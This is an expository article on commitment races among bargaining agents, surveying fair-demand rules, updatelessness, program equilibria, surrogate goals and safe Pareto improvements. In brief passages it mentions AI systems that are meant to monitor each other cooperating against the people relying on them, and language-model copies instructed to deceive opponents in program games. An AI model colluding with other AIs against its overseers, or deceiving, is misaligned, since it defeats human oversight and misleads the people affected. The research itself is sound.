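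Concern for reputation is another restraint, and it works among people. Even a selfish child may refuse to hand over his lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo accepts that when the stakes are low, concern for reputation usually outweighs the immediate consequences, but he gives several reasons why it might fail to restrain powerful AIs. They could make a devastating commitment by altering their code, whereas people can rarely choose to become resolute for life. Others might be unable to retaliate against them. They might also doubt that they will meet many other powerful agents who would exploit a sign of weakness. And people sometimes make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority governs them.

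Reputation doesn't always favour resistance either. Folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, show that patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes as equilibria. In repeated Chicken, if everyone expects Row to insist in every round whatever happens, Column does best to yield each time, so Row's reputation helps it keep exploiting Column.

### Making early demands unprofitable

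A race begins only if an agent that learns of a commitment is likely to give in to it. Suppose two players divide $10, and one announces that it will accept no less than $6. A consequentialist responder takes the remaining $4. A responder that considers $5 fair could instead accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the player making the demand gets slightly less than $5 on average. In general, it accepts a demand for d dollars with a probability just below 5/d.

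| Demand | Chance that the responder accepts | Demander's average | Responder's average | Responder's payoff if it always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | just below 83% | just below $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $8 | just below 63% | just below $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | just below 56% | just below $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

A demander that knows this rule can't gain by asking for more than $5, however early it commits. The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreement. In the shared-resource example, the agent that considers 50 units fair would accept a demand for 67 about three quarters of the time. The agents would fight roughly a quarter of the time, rather than every time, as they would if both had made rigid commitments.

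The arithmetic shows only that a greedy demand doesn't benefit the agent making it when the responder is known to follow the rule. As the last two columns show, the responder loses something each time it applies the rule, so a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would abandon the rule once it faced a fixed demand. To keep following the rule, the responder must therefore bind itself to it or be the kind of agent that doesn't reconsider.

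Some demanders may also fail to respond to the rule. A demander might have bound itself to ask for $9 before learning how this responder behaves, perhaps because it expected to meet mostly consequentialists. It might also refuse to learn about the responder for fear of losing its bargaining position. The responder then avoids rewarding the demand, but still gets only $0.56 on average. Similarly, nobody could exploit Parfit's threat-ignorer, but he still died in the explosion when he refused the coconut. Nobody has yet turned the rule for dividing money into a decision theory that covers every kind of conflict.

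### Updateless agents

Some decision theorists have proposed updatelessness as a more general way to stop discovered commitments from swaying an agent. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates the idea with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who knows exactly how she will respond to each of its moves. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before choosing. If only the predictor swerves, Alice loses nothing. If it drives straight, she loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if they crash.

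If Alice takes the predictor's move as given, she will swerve whenever it drives straight. The predictor foresees this, so it drives straight. An updateless Alice instead compares whole policies. If her policy is to drive straight whatever happens, the predictor foresees that driving straight would cause a crash, so it swerves and she loses nothing. She acts after the predictor, but it responds to her policy, so her policy comes first in the sense that matters for the race.

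It might seem that an updateless agent has no need to hurry, since bad news about others' commitments doesn't sway it. But its policy depends on what it believed when it became updateless. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it as soon as possible, when they have thought least. (Years earlier he had resolved to be updateless himself, and he was later glad that he had no way of binding himself to it.)

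Two updateless agents can also crash when they play Chicken. Suppose each chooses between a firm policy, which always insists, and a flexible policy, which yields to a firm opponent and tosses a coin with another flexible agent. As in the earlier version of Chicken with a coin toss, being firm is better if the other agent is more than 50% likely to be flexible. If both agents start out 60% confident that the other is flexible, both choose to be firm, and they crash. An ordinary agent that discovered the other's firm policy in time would yield and get 1. An updateless agent insists anyway, because it still follows the policy that looked best given its original beliefs. If its initial confidence had been below 50%, the same reasoning would have made it flexible, and a firm opponent could then have exploited it indefinitely.

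Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, criticises the idea that superintelligent agents will avoid such conflicts simply by being updateless. He grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that wants to do as well as possible by its initial beliefs. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they would fail to coordinate more often and because of what he calls trapped priors. A prior is an agent's initial belief, and it is trapped if it leads to a policy that stops the agent from acting on evidence that the belief was wrong.

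The two firm drivers illustrate both problems. An agent has to respond to new information to correct its mistakes, but other agents can exploit its responses. The calculation for Chicken proves that updateless agents can clash if they start with certain beliefs. Soto's claim about their average performance is an informal judgement, since it depends on which beliefs real agents would start with.

### When a new possibility comes to mind

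An early commitment may also be bad because the agent never thought of some possibility. Macé and colleagues worry, for example, that a young AI might fail to imagine what its future bargaining partners consider fair. They illustrate the problem by adding a "crazy" predictor, which drives straight regardless of Alice's policy.

If Alice knows from the start that the predictor is crazy with probability p, she loses 10p on average by always driving straight, because she crashes only into the crazy type. She loses 1 by swerving whenever the predictor drives straight. She should therefore always drive straight if p is below 10% and swerve if it is higher.

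Suppose the crazy type has never occurred to Alice, so she chooses the firm policy. She sees the predictor drive straight, which she had thought impossible, and realises the predictor might be crazy. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and crashes. An *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given this possibility at the beginning, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice is open-minded and decides the probability should have been 20%, she swerves.

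An ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. It knows that she will think of the crazy type and swerve, so it drives straight. Against this predictor, she loses 1, whereas closed-minded Alice would lose nothing. But by her revised beliefs, she would lose 2 on average by being firm, because of the crazy predictor. No policy in this example is both best by her revised beliefs and safe from exploitation. Macé and colleagues define one version of open-mindedness that prioritizes doing what is best and another that prioritizes avoiding exploitation. They prefer the first, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

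The example proves that the two aims can conflict. The general definitions are informal, though Macé and colleagues say an existing formalism for games with growing awareness could make them rigorous. They leave open how an agent should decide what probability it should have given something it had never considered, and this probability determines what Alice does.

Open-mindedness also corrects only the mistakes an agent makes because it hasn't considered something. An agent that had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could reconsider its punishment of anyone who demands more than the Nash solution, but one that knew of both and wrongly thought it would almost never meet a believer in Kalai-Smorodinsky would have nothing new to consider. Open-minded agents might also choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues mention that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to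 simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. That would give an agent a reason to stop reconsidering, and the race could start again.

### Is it an easy problem for a superintelligence?

The most optimistic view is the title of an April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). According to Soto, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly expects superintelligences to be intelligent enough to reach outcomes that can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off.

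Soto accepts that superintelligences will probably solve many tasks that seem impossible to people, but doubts that this is enough reason to expect them to coordinate. Coordination is difficult partly because it depends on several agents at once. A more intelligent agent can predict others better and invent better agreements, but its intelligence doesn't determine which division it considers fair. The agent may also be unable to use its intelligence if it has already bound itself, or may choose not to look at what others have done because it expects to lose by looking. An AI that learned to bargain from people might also inherit their weaknesses.

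None of this proves that superintelligences would clash. They might find ways to prove their intentions that people can't use, and they would have a strong incentive to look. But optimists would need to show that agents with different starting points converge on compatible policies before they bind themselves, and general intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

### A boomerang for the steering wheel

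Agents could also change how commitments take effect, so that early mistakes are less dangerous. Under the proposed boomerang protocol, agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. The name comes from the driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window: here the wheel flies back, and the driver has one chance to catch it. The protocol has four rules:

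1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period after the agent publishes it, and the agent cannot shorten this period.
2. Before the period ends, the agent decides whether to keep or cancel the commitment. It submits this decision in sealed form and reveals it afterwards. Anyone else who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent's decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment becomes final earlier.
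4. An agent may invite someone whose commitment becomes final earlier to make that decision depend on its own later one. The other agent can refuse.

Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken, and a driver gets 10 for winning, −20 for swerving alone and −100 in a crash. Alice commits to driving straight on one second after the start. Bob does the same a second later, before he has noticed her commitment. In the ordinary game they would crash. With a tentative period of one minute, both have time to see the conflict, and the system has recorded that Alice was first. Bob can now make his decision depend on hers:

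| Bob's payoff | Alice keeps her commitment | Alice cancels hers |
|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps his whatever she does | −100 | 10 |
| Bob keeps his only if she cancels hers | −20 | 10 |

The conditional decision is never worse for Bob, and it is much better if Alice keeps her commitment. Alice can't see his sealed decision, so Bob can't scare her by choosing the reckless one. If she expects him to choose sensibly, she keeps her commitment and gets 10. Sealing also prevents a new race to announce a final decision first.

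The fourth rule lets them improve on a hasty result. Bob might offer to stop his car, publicly admit that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1, if she stops too. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20. She can't safely cancel her commitment unless Bob is bound to his side of the deal, so Bob invites her to make her decision depend on his later one. But she can refuse his offers in the hope of a better one, and they may run out of time if she waits too long, so the protocol also needs a deadline for new offers.

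The protocol makes losing the race to commit first less dangerous, but it doesn't end the race, since Alice still gets her way by publishing one second before Bob. Bob might also recklessly keep his commitment so that future opponents will fear him. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but would also stop agents from earning a reputation for fairness. An agent could also get around the second rule by publicly announcing its decision and paying a reliable go-between to seal and submit it. The others would believe the announcement but couldn't prove that they knew the sealed decision, so they couldn't use the rule to cancel the commitment.

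The largest weakness is that agents might make their commitments elsewhere. An agent that can privately rewrite its own code can bind itself without a registry, and may have done so before the tentative period begins. The system could penalise agents that do this, but enforcing penalties takes effort, and each participant would prefer others to make it. Agents may be more willing to join before they know who will have the advantage, which is a reason to set up the system early. Even then, the case for the protocol rests on worked examples, and there is no proof that agents would choose to use it.

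## Can agents make their commitments depend on each other's?

Under the boomerang protocol, Bob can make his decision depend on Alice's because hers becomes final first. If each commitment depended on the other at the same moment, there might be no way to satisfy both. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises, because each price would have to be below the other. Other promises can be kept in more than one way. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to doing whatever the other does, they could both cooperate or both defect.

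The solution is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment, not on the action that results from it. A shop can promise to charge $450 if its rival's advertisement has a certain wording, because the wording is fixed before anyone works out a price. Program games apply this idea to software by having each player submit a program that can read the other's program before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

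### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz showed that two programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Each compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the texts are identical, and defects otherwise. (The same program appears in a 1984 paper by McAfee, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out.)

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 11 and leaves the other with 0. If both submit the matching program, each gets 10. Now suppose Row submits anything else. Column's program finds a different text and defects, so Row's payoff depends only on what its new program does against a defector:

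- if it defects, Row gets 1;
- if it cooperates, Row gets 0;
- if it randomises, Row gets something in between;
- if it never finishes running, the rules have to assign it an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests defection, which would give Row 1.

So neither Row nor Column can do better than 10. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so allowing conditional programs doesn't guarantee cooperation.

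Agents can also make such commitments without software. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, each side in a divorce hires a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than the alternatives, and both sides can settle amicably.

The matching program cooperates only with an exact copy of its own code, whereas a lawyer can recognise another flexible lawyer without being identical to them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that the program defects even against a copy that differs only by a comment in the code. Two programmers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write it differently, so their programs would defect against each other.

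### Programs that look for a proof

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that base their choice on what the other program will do, regardless of how its code is written. The main example is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No other program can exploit DUPOC, as long as DUPOC's proof system proves only true statements.

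Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about it. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted that the proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

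The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, that takes the length of proofs into account. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a short enough proof, then the statement does have such a proof. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. A short proof of it would make both programs cooperate, which would make it true. The argument avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself:

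1. Logicians can construct a sentence that amounts to "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate."
2. If the programs could verify that sentence, they could also verify that they will cooperate.
3. Verifying that they will cooperate makes them cooperate, so the sentence is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 can themselves be written out as a proof of the sentence. The programs can find this proof, so they cooperate.

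Two DUPOCs form a program equilibrium. Neither player can improve on its payoff of 10 by replacing its program, because getting 11 requires defecting while the other player cooperates, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Unlike with exact matching, many replacements do just as well, including a program that always cooperates. If programs that always cooperate became common, others could exploit them. PrudentBot, a program from earlier work, doesn't cooperate with them, because it also requires a proof that the other program defects against unconditional defectors.

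### Surprises and open problems

DUPOC's mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other if the proof length limit k is large, even though CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC because it gives others the benefit of the doubt and never exploits a cooperator. By the same reasoning as before, a short proof that they defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists and they find it. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of that defection is short enough.

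Critch and colleagues argue that if two companies or other institutions cooperate mainly because neither can tell what the other will do, they may start to defect once they can inspect each other. They conclude that an institution that expects to become transparent should first change its own policy to one more like DUPOC's. They argue this by analogy and haven't tested it on real institutions.

They also list ten open problems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on four of them, using one particular proof system. Two more programs appear in these problems: the conditional cooperator, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too", and the pre-emptive defector, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect".

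| Question | Critch and colleagues | Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against CUPOD | Conjecture: only DUPOC defects | Conjecture proved |
| DUPOC against the pre-emptive defector | Open | Both defect |
| CUPOD against the conditional cooperator | Three possible outcomes | Depends on an unsolved question about proof lengths |
| Can PrudentBot work with limited computing power? | Open | Yes |

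The proof of how DUPOC plays against CUPOD uses symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had noticed this, but the swap didn't extend to the proof system that both programs use. Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system in which the same swap turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC and CUPOD therefore take opposite actions when they meet, and since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC must be the one that defects.

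They also found that the pre-emptive defector defects against every program if its length limit is large enough. A proof of "if I cooperate, the other will defect" would make it defect, and an "if" statement counts as true in logic when its first half is false. Finding a proof would therefore make the statement true, whatever the other program does. Critch and colleagues had set their readers an exercise, marked "easy", whose answer was that the pre-emptive defector cooperates with a program that always cooperates. The error lends some support to Critch and colleagues' main point, that people can't reliably predict what such programs will do even when they have the complete code.

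A proof-checking program has verified these results, so they are unlikely to contain a similar mistake. But Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs do without running them, because an exhaustive search for proofs would take too long to be practical. Another of the ten problems is whether two versions of DUPOC with a more efficient search could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

### Programs that simulate each other

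A program can run the other program to see what it does, instead of looking for a proof. If both do this, each simulation contains another simulation, and the process may never end. One remedy is for each program to cooperate outright with probability e, and otherwise to simulate the other program's response to it and copy the result. With e = 5%, the chain of simulations stops after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so two such programs always cooperate, even if their code differs.

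To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose a player replaces its program with one that cooperates with probability p. The simulating program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the player who deviates expects

1 − p + 10(e + (1 − e)p)

The player's expected payoff rises with p as long as e is below 90%, so the player does best by cooperating, which earns 10. With e = 5%, a program that always defects averages only 1.5. Critch and colleagues report that Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed cooperation through mutual simulation in 2019, thinks it takes less computation than searching for proofs. They reply that a well-directed proof search can be even faster.

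### When programs see only part of each other

Real agents may know only roughly what program they face. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other might be. They prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes, only the pure equilibria of the original game remain, so conditional programs achieve nothing new. Testing a program on known inputs doesn't detect such a swap if the program can tell a test from the real game.

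They also ran simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, each of which cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced a program it would cooperate with. When 50% confidence was enough, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the signals removed 14% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity, or 7% if the signals came from the code and not from behaviour. When programs required certainty, only complete transparency was enough. The exact figures depend on which eight programs the researchers chose. (Duclaux and colleagues see a danger in this, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other might cooperate against the people relying on them.)

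### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write strategic programs. They showed several models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code, compared with 50% for random guessing.

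They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a game, and then the copy that wrote it saw the opponent's program and wrote a new one. There were ten of these cycles. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies did not substantially outperform their opponents. But in a simulation where the more successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, and the plain payoff-maximisers won in a second game involving coins on a grid.

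The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up as simple variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat depends on repeated play, so the experiment is better evidence that models can understand each other's code than that they would reach Tennenholtz's equilibrium in a single round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention a 2020 study by Hutter in which learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to cooperate.

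### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

Both of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games have an obvious cooperative outcome. When players want different outcomes, conditional commitments create a new problem, which follows from Kalai and colleagues' theorem.

In any game, there is a payoff that a player can secure even if the other does its worst. In Chicken it is 1, because a driver facing an opponent who insists can still yield. The theorem says that in any game with two players and finitely many actions, a suitable set of commitment devices makes every achievable combination of average payoffs an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least this minimum. It assumes that

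- both players know the game and its payoffs;
- the devices bind the players, read each other perfectly, and always produce a definite action;
- each player can decline to commit and take any action privately;
- players can choose their devices at random.

In the proof, each device contains a plan for both players, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the plans are identical, the devices add the numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result as a shared random number to carry out the plan. If the plans differ, both devices take their fall-back actions, which the players choose to hold each other's payoff down. A player therefore never gains by proposing a different plan. Neither player can bias the shared number either, because if one player's number is completely random, so is the fractional part of the sum.

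Kalai and colleagues give a simpler version for two people who both want something only one can have, such as custody of a child. Each seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. The first person wins if the numbers match, and the second wins if they don't. A person who picks at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other writes.

Programs can reach more outcomes if they share a source of randomness. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only programs that randomise separately. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, where one player has to give way, randomising separately gives each player an expected payoff of at most 3.125 in a symmetric equilibrium, while using a shared die gives each player 5.

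In Chicken, the theorem allows any payoffs that total no more than 4 and give each driver at least 1. The drivers can get 2 each, or 3 and 1, or 2.5 and 1.5. They can even get 1 each by agreeing to crash half the time, since neither could do better by rejecting the plan. The drivers still have to choose among these equilibria, as do the players with private information in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem.

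### Two reasonable programs that crash

Suppose Row is used to having the right of way on this road. Its program contains a plan to roll a shared die so that three times out of four Row insists and Column yields, and otherwise Column insists and Row yields. Row would then average 2.5 and Column 1.5. Column's program contains a plan for both drivers to yield, for 2 each. Each program follows its plan if the other program contains the same plan, and otherwise insists.

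| | Column: both yield | Column: Row insists 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Row: both yield | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: Row insists 75% of the time | 0, 0 | 2.5, 1.5 |

Two copies of either program would be in equilibrium. But when Row and Column each submit the program they favour, the programs read each other correctly, detect that their plans differ, and each carries out its own plan. The drivers crash, although each would have preferred the other's plan to a crash.

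A gentler fall-back action wouldn't support the agreement. If Row's program yielded whenever the plans differed, Column could submit a program that always insists and get 3. But the threat that deters cheating also makes the drivers crash when they honestly disagree about the plan. This can happen even when they agree on the payoffs. A plan in which both yield and a plan in which a shared coin decides who insists are each worth 2 to both drivers, but if each driver submits a different one, the programs don't find a match and the drivers crash.

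Programs that accept more than one plan reduce the danger. Suppose a firm program accepts only its owner's plan, while a flexible one accepts either, and two flexible programs choose between the plans with a shared coin. Row then gets 2.5 by being firm against a flexible Column, 2.25 if both are flexible, and 2 by being flexible against a firm Column. This is another game of Chicken, but a much safer one. In the mixed equilibrium, Row is firm one time in seven and Column one time in nine, so they crash less than 2% of the time. This assumes that both sides know in advance which two plans they might have to accept. (Programs that renegotiate when their plans differ are another possibility.)

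Kalai and colleagues recognise that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They think the two would probably settle on the same contract if they could talk first, even if nothing they said was binding. That seems right if both mainly want a deal, but talking also lets each side announce the contract it will insist on.

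### Who goes first when both submit at once?

In a program game, each player submits a program without seeing the other's, so neither can lead. The programs can still respond to each other, unlike blind commitments to fixed actions.

However, someone has to set up the procedure. Kalai and colleagues ask whether an outside body would supply the commitment devices or the players would develop them themselves. In their example of the two shops, the newspaper has to reject advertisements that don't lead to definite prices. An organiser with this power can also influence who gets what. If it accepted only one plan for Chicken, or merely printed one on the entry form, it would largely settle the division.

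A player may also bind itself before the procedure begins. In Chicken, Row can regain the leader's advantage by proving a day early that it will submit a program that always insists. Column has the same incentive, so the two players can end up in another commitment race before the program game starts.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, committing early does no harm and can help. If Row commits to always defecting, Column defects too, and Row gets 1. If Row instead publishes the matching program and commits to submitting it, Column has the exact text it needs to copy in order to cooperate, and both get 10.

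Critch and colleagues suggest that players who understand each other well enough to reach a Nash equilibrium could often use that understanding to do better. If they are institutions or programs that can repair themselves, they could change their own rules and then reveal the change. This works well in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is glad to become a conditional cooperator if the other does too. In Chicken, however, each player would rather keep its own plan and have the other change.

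## Can agents limit the damage when their commitments clash?

If neither player will give up its plan, the two may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to clash. Opposing armies have sometimes let two champions fight on everyone's behalf, so that one side still lost the dispute but far fewer people died. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. (One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.)

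Ordinary compromises often fail because players disagree about what would happen without them. In Chicken, tossing a coin to decide who yields is worth 2 to each driver. But a driver who expects the other to yield expects to get 3, so the coin toss seems worse to that driver. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that drivers have a reason to say they expect the other to yield even when they don't. Making the crash milder is easier to agree on, because the drivers don't have to settle who would have won.

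### Softening the crash

Suppose the drivers pad their cars, so that a crash is worth 0.8 to each instead of 0. In the original mixed equilibrium, each driver insists half the time. If they keep doing so, the four outcomes are equally likely, and each driver's expected payoff rises from 1.5 to (2 + 3 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 1.7.

But padding also makes insisting less risky. If the other driver yields with probability p, yielding is worth 1 + p and insisting is now worth 3p + 0.8(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/6, so in the new mixed equilibrium each driver insists 83% of the time.

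| | Each insists | Chance of a crash | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash worth 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Crash worth 0.8, same behaviour | 50% | 25% | 1.7 |
| Crash worth 0.8, new mixed equilibrium | 83% | 69% | 1.17 |

Padding leaves the drivers worse off. The exact figure depends on their finding the new equilibrium, but padding makes insisting more tempting whether or not they find it. For example, a driver who thinks the other will yield 40% of the time prefers to yield in the original game but to insist in the padded one.

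A safe Pareto improvement therefore has to make the clash less damaging without changing what the players demand. If demands rose, clashes would become more common, and if one player demanded less, the other could take advantage. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes the general idea as making conflict less damaging while committing to bargain as if it were still just as damaging.

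### Instructions for representatives

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements for players who have representatives play a game for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. The players can instead agree to tell their representatives to consider only some of the available actions and to value outcomes differently than the players do.

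Suppose two countries dispute a border. Each sends a representative, who brings either an army or a few unarmed guards and then insists or yields. If both bring armies, the payoffs are those of Chicken, and if both then insist, they have a war worth 0 to each. If both bring guards, the payoffs are the same, except that if both insist, they have a scuffle worth 0.8 to each. If only one brings an army, that representative's country gets 4 and the other gets −1. Bringing an army is better whatever the other side does, so by default the representatives play Chicken with armies.

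Now the countries bind their representatives to bring only guards *and* to treat a scuffle as if it were worth 0. Under these preferences, the representatives are still playing Chicken with its original payoffs, so if they would have insisted half the time with armies, they insist half the time with guards. The only change in the countries' material payoffs is that a scuffle replaces a war. Without the second instruction, the representatives would be playing the padded game and would have a reason to insist more often.

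The argument makes two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never take an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure, meaning that one becomes the other when somebody relabels the actions and rescales each player's payoffs.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) applies the second assumption only to games from which the bad actions have already been removed. Neither assumption requires predicting which equilibrium the representatives will reach, or whether they will reach one. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to an outsider who can choose which of several games other people will play and has a stake in the outcome.

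The second assumption is questionable because custom can decide which equilibrium players reach, as on Myerson's two islands. Representatives who are used to giving way to armies might not give way to guards, even if their instructions make the payoffs identical. The assumption is more plausible for software that responds only to payoffs.

### Surrogate goals

A player can also redirect threats without the other side's agreement by adopting a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to attract threats that would otherwise target what the player originally values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

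Suppose Bob threatens to burn down Alice's warehouse unless she pays him 30. The warehouse is worth 100 to her, and burning it would cost him 10. Alice pays 60% of the time and refuses otherwise, to make threats less profitable. She could then protect herself as follows:

1. Alice builds a successor to bargain for her. It has all her goals, but it also dislikes the melting of a certain worthless coin as much as the loss of the warehouse.
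2. Bob verifies that the successor really has this goal.
3. The successor is as likely to pay when Bob threatens the coin as when he threatens the warehouse.
4. Melting the coin would cost Bob only 9, so he prefers to threaten the coin.
5. If the successor refuses, Bob melts the coin, and Alice loses nothing that she originally valued.

| Average material payoff | Bob threatens the warehouse | Bob threatens the coin |
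|---|---|---|
| Bob | 14 | 14.4 |
| Alice | −58 | −18 |

The successor still expects −58 by its adopted preferences, so it has as much reason as Alice had to bargain carefully. If it paid only 40% of the time when Bob threatened the coin, he would average 6.6 and go back to threatening the warehouse. If it paid 80% of the time, he would average 22.2, which would make threatening Alice more attractive.

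The coin protects Alice when a threat fails, but it doesn't spare her from having to pay. With a suitable surrogate goal, the fatal lapse of memory in Parfit's coconut story would have caused only a harmless loss.

An agent may not need to change what it wants. DiGiovanni describes a more general version in which the agent only adopts a policy of conceding to surrogate threats as readily as to equally credible real ones. If the other side, Bob, doubts that the agent will stick to this policy, the agent can make surrogate threats more attractive to him. For instance, if carrying out a surrogate threat would lower Bob's payoff by 5, the agent could respond as it would to a real threat that would lower his payoff by 10.

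### Renegotiation programs

Players that submit programs able to read each other have another option. A renegotiation program contains the player's original program, which fixes its demand, and adds a procedure for dealing with a clash:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, act as the original program would.
2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
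3. If the result is wasteful, compare the better outcomes that the two programs propose. If the proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, do what the original programs would have done.

In DiGiovanni's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI, and each will try to seize control if they fail to agree. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but both also propose fighting for control without doomsday devices if the demands conflict. The agents still fight, but both prefer this fight to the original outcome.

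Agents could go further and commit to honouring the result of a simulated war. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's territorial dispute, a strong Country 2 expects 0.6 from a real war and Country 1 expects 0.2. A lottery with the same odds of winning would give them 0.7 and 0.3, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. Neither has to accept that 0.7 is a fair share for Country 2, but they do have to agree on the odds, or on a simulation that produces them, which is difficult if each side is hiding its strength.

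### Would each player choose to renegotiate?

Everyone does at least as well if everyone makes these changes, but each player decides for itself whether to make them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when a player would choose to do so. In the paper, each player submits the program that is best according to its beliefs about the other players' programs, and those beliefs may be wrong.

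One example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither principal gets anything. Suppose each principal thinks the other has probably submitted a program that asks for its own principal's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists. Each then submits a program that always insists, and the meeting never takes place. If both programs had also proposed slot 3 in case of a clash, each principal would have got 1.

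A player can turn any program into a renegotiation program without expecting to lose, provided it is certain that nobody will punish it for offering to renegotiate. There are three cases:

- If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the player's program acts as it originally would have, and the other responds as it originally would have.
- If both renegotiate but propose different outcomes, both fall back on their original programs.
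- If they propose the same outcome, both players do at least as well as before.

Strictly, this proves only that renegotiating is no worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues add the assumption that players who are indifferent will choose it.

The second case is a serious gap, because players who can't agree on a plan may not agree on a fallback either. DiGiovanni and colleagues close part of it by letting each program list a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on the other program's set. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap that neither player can improve on without hurting the other.

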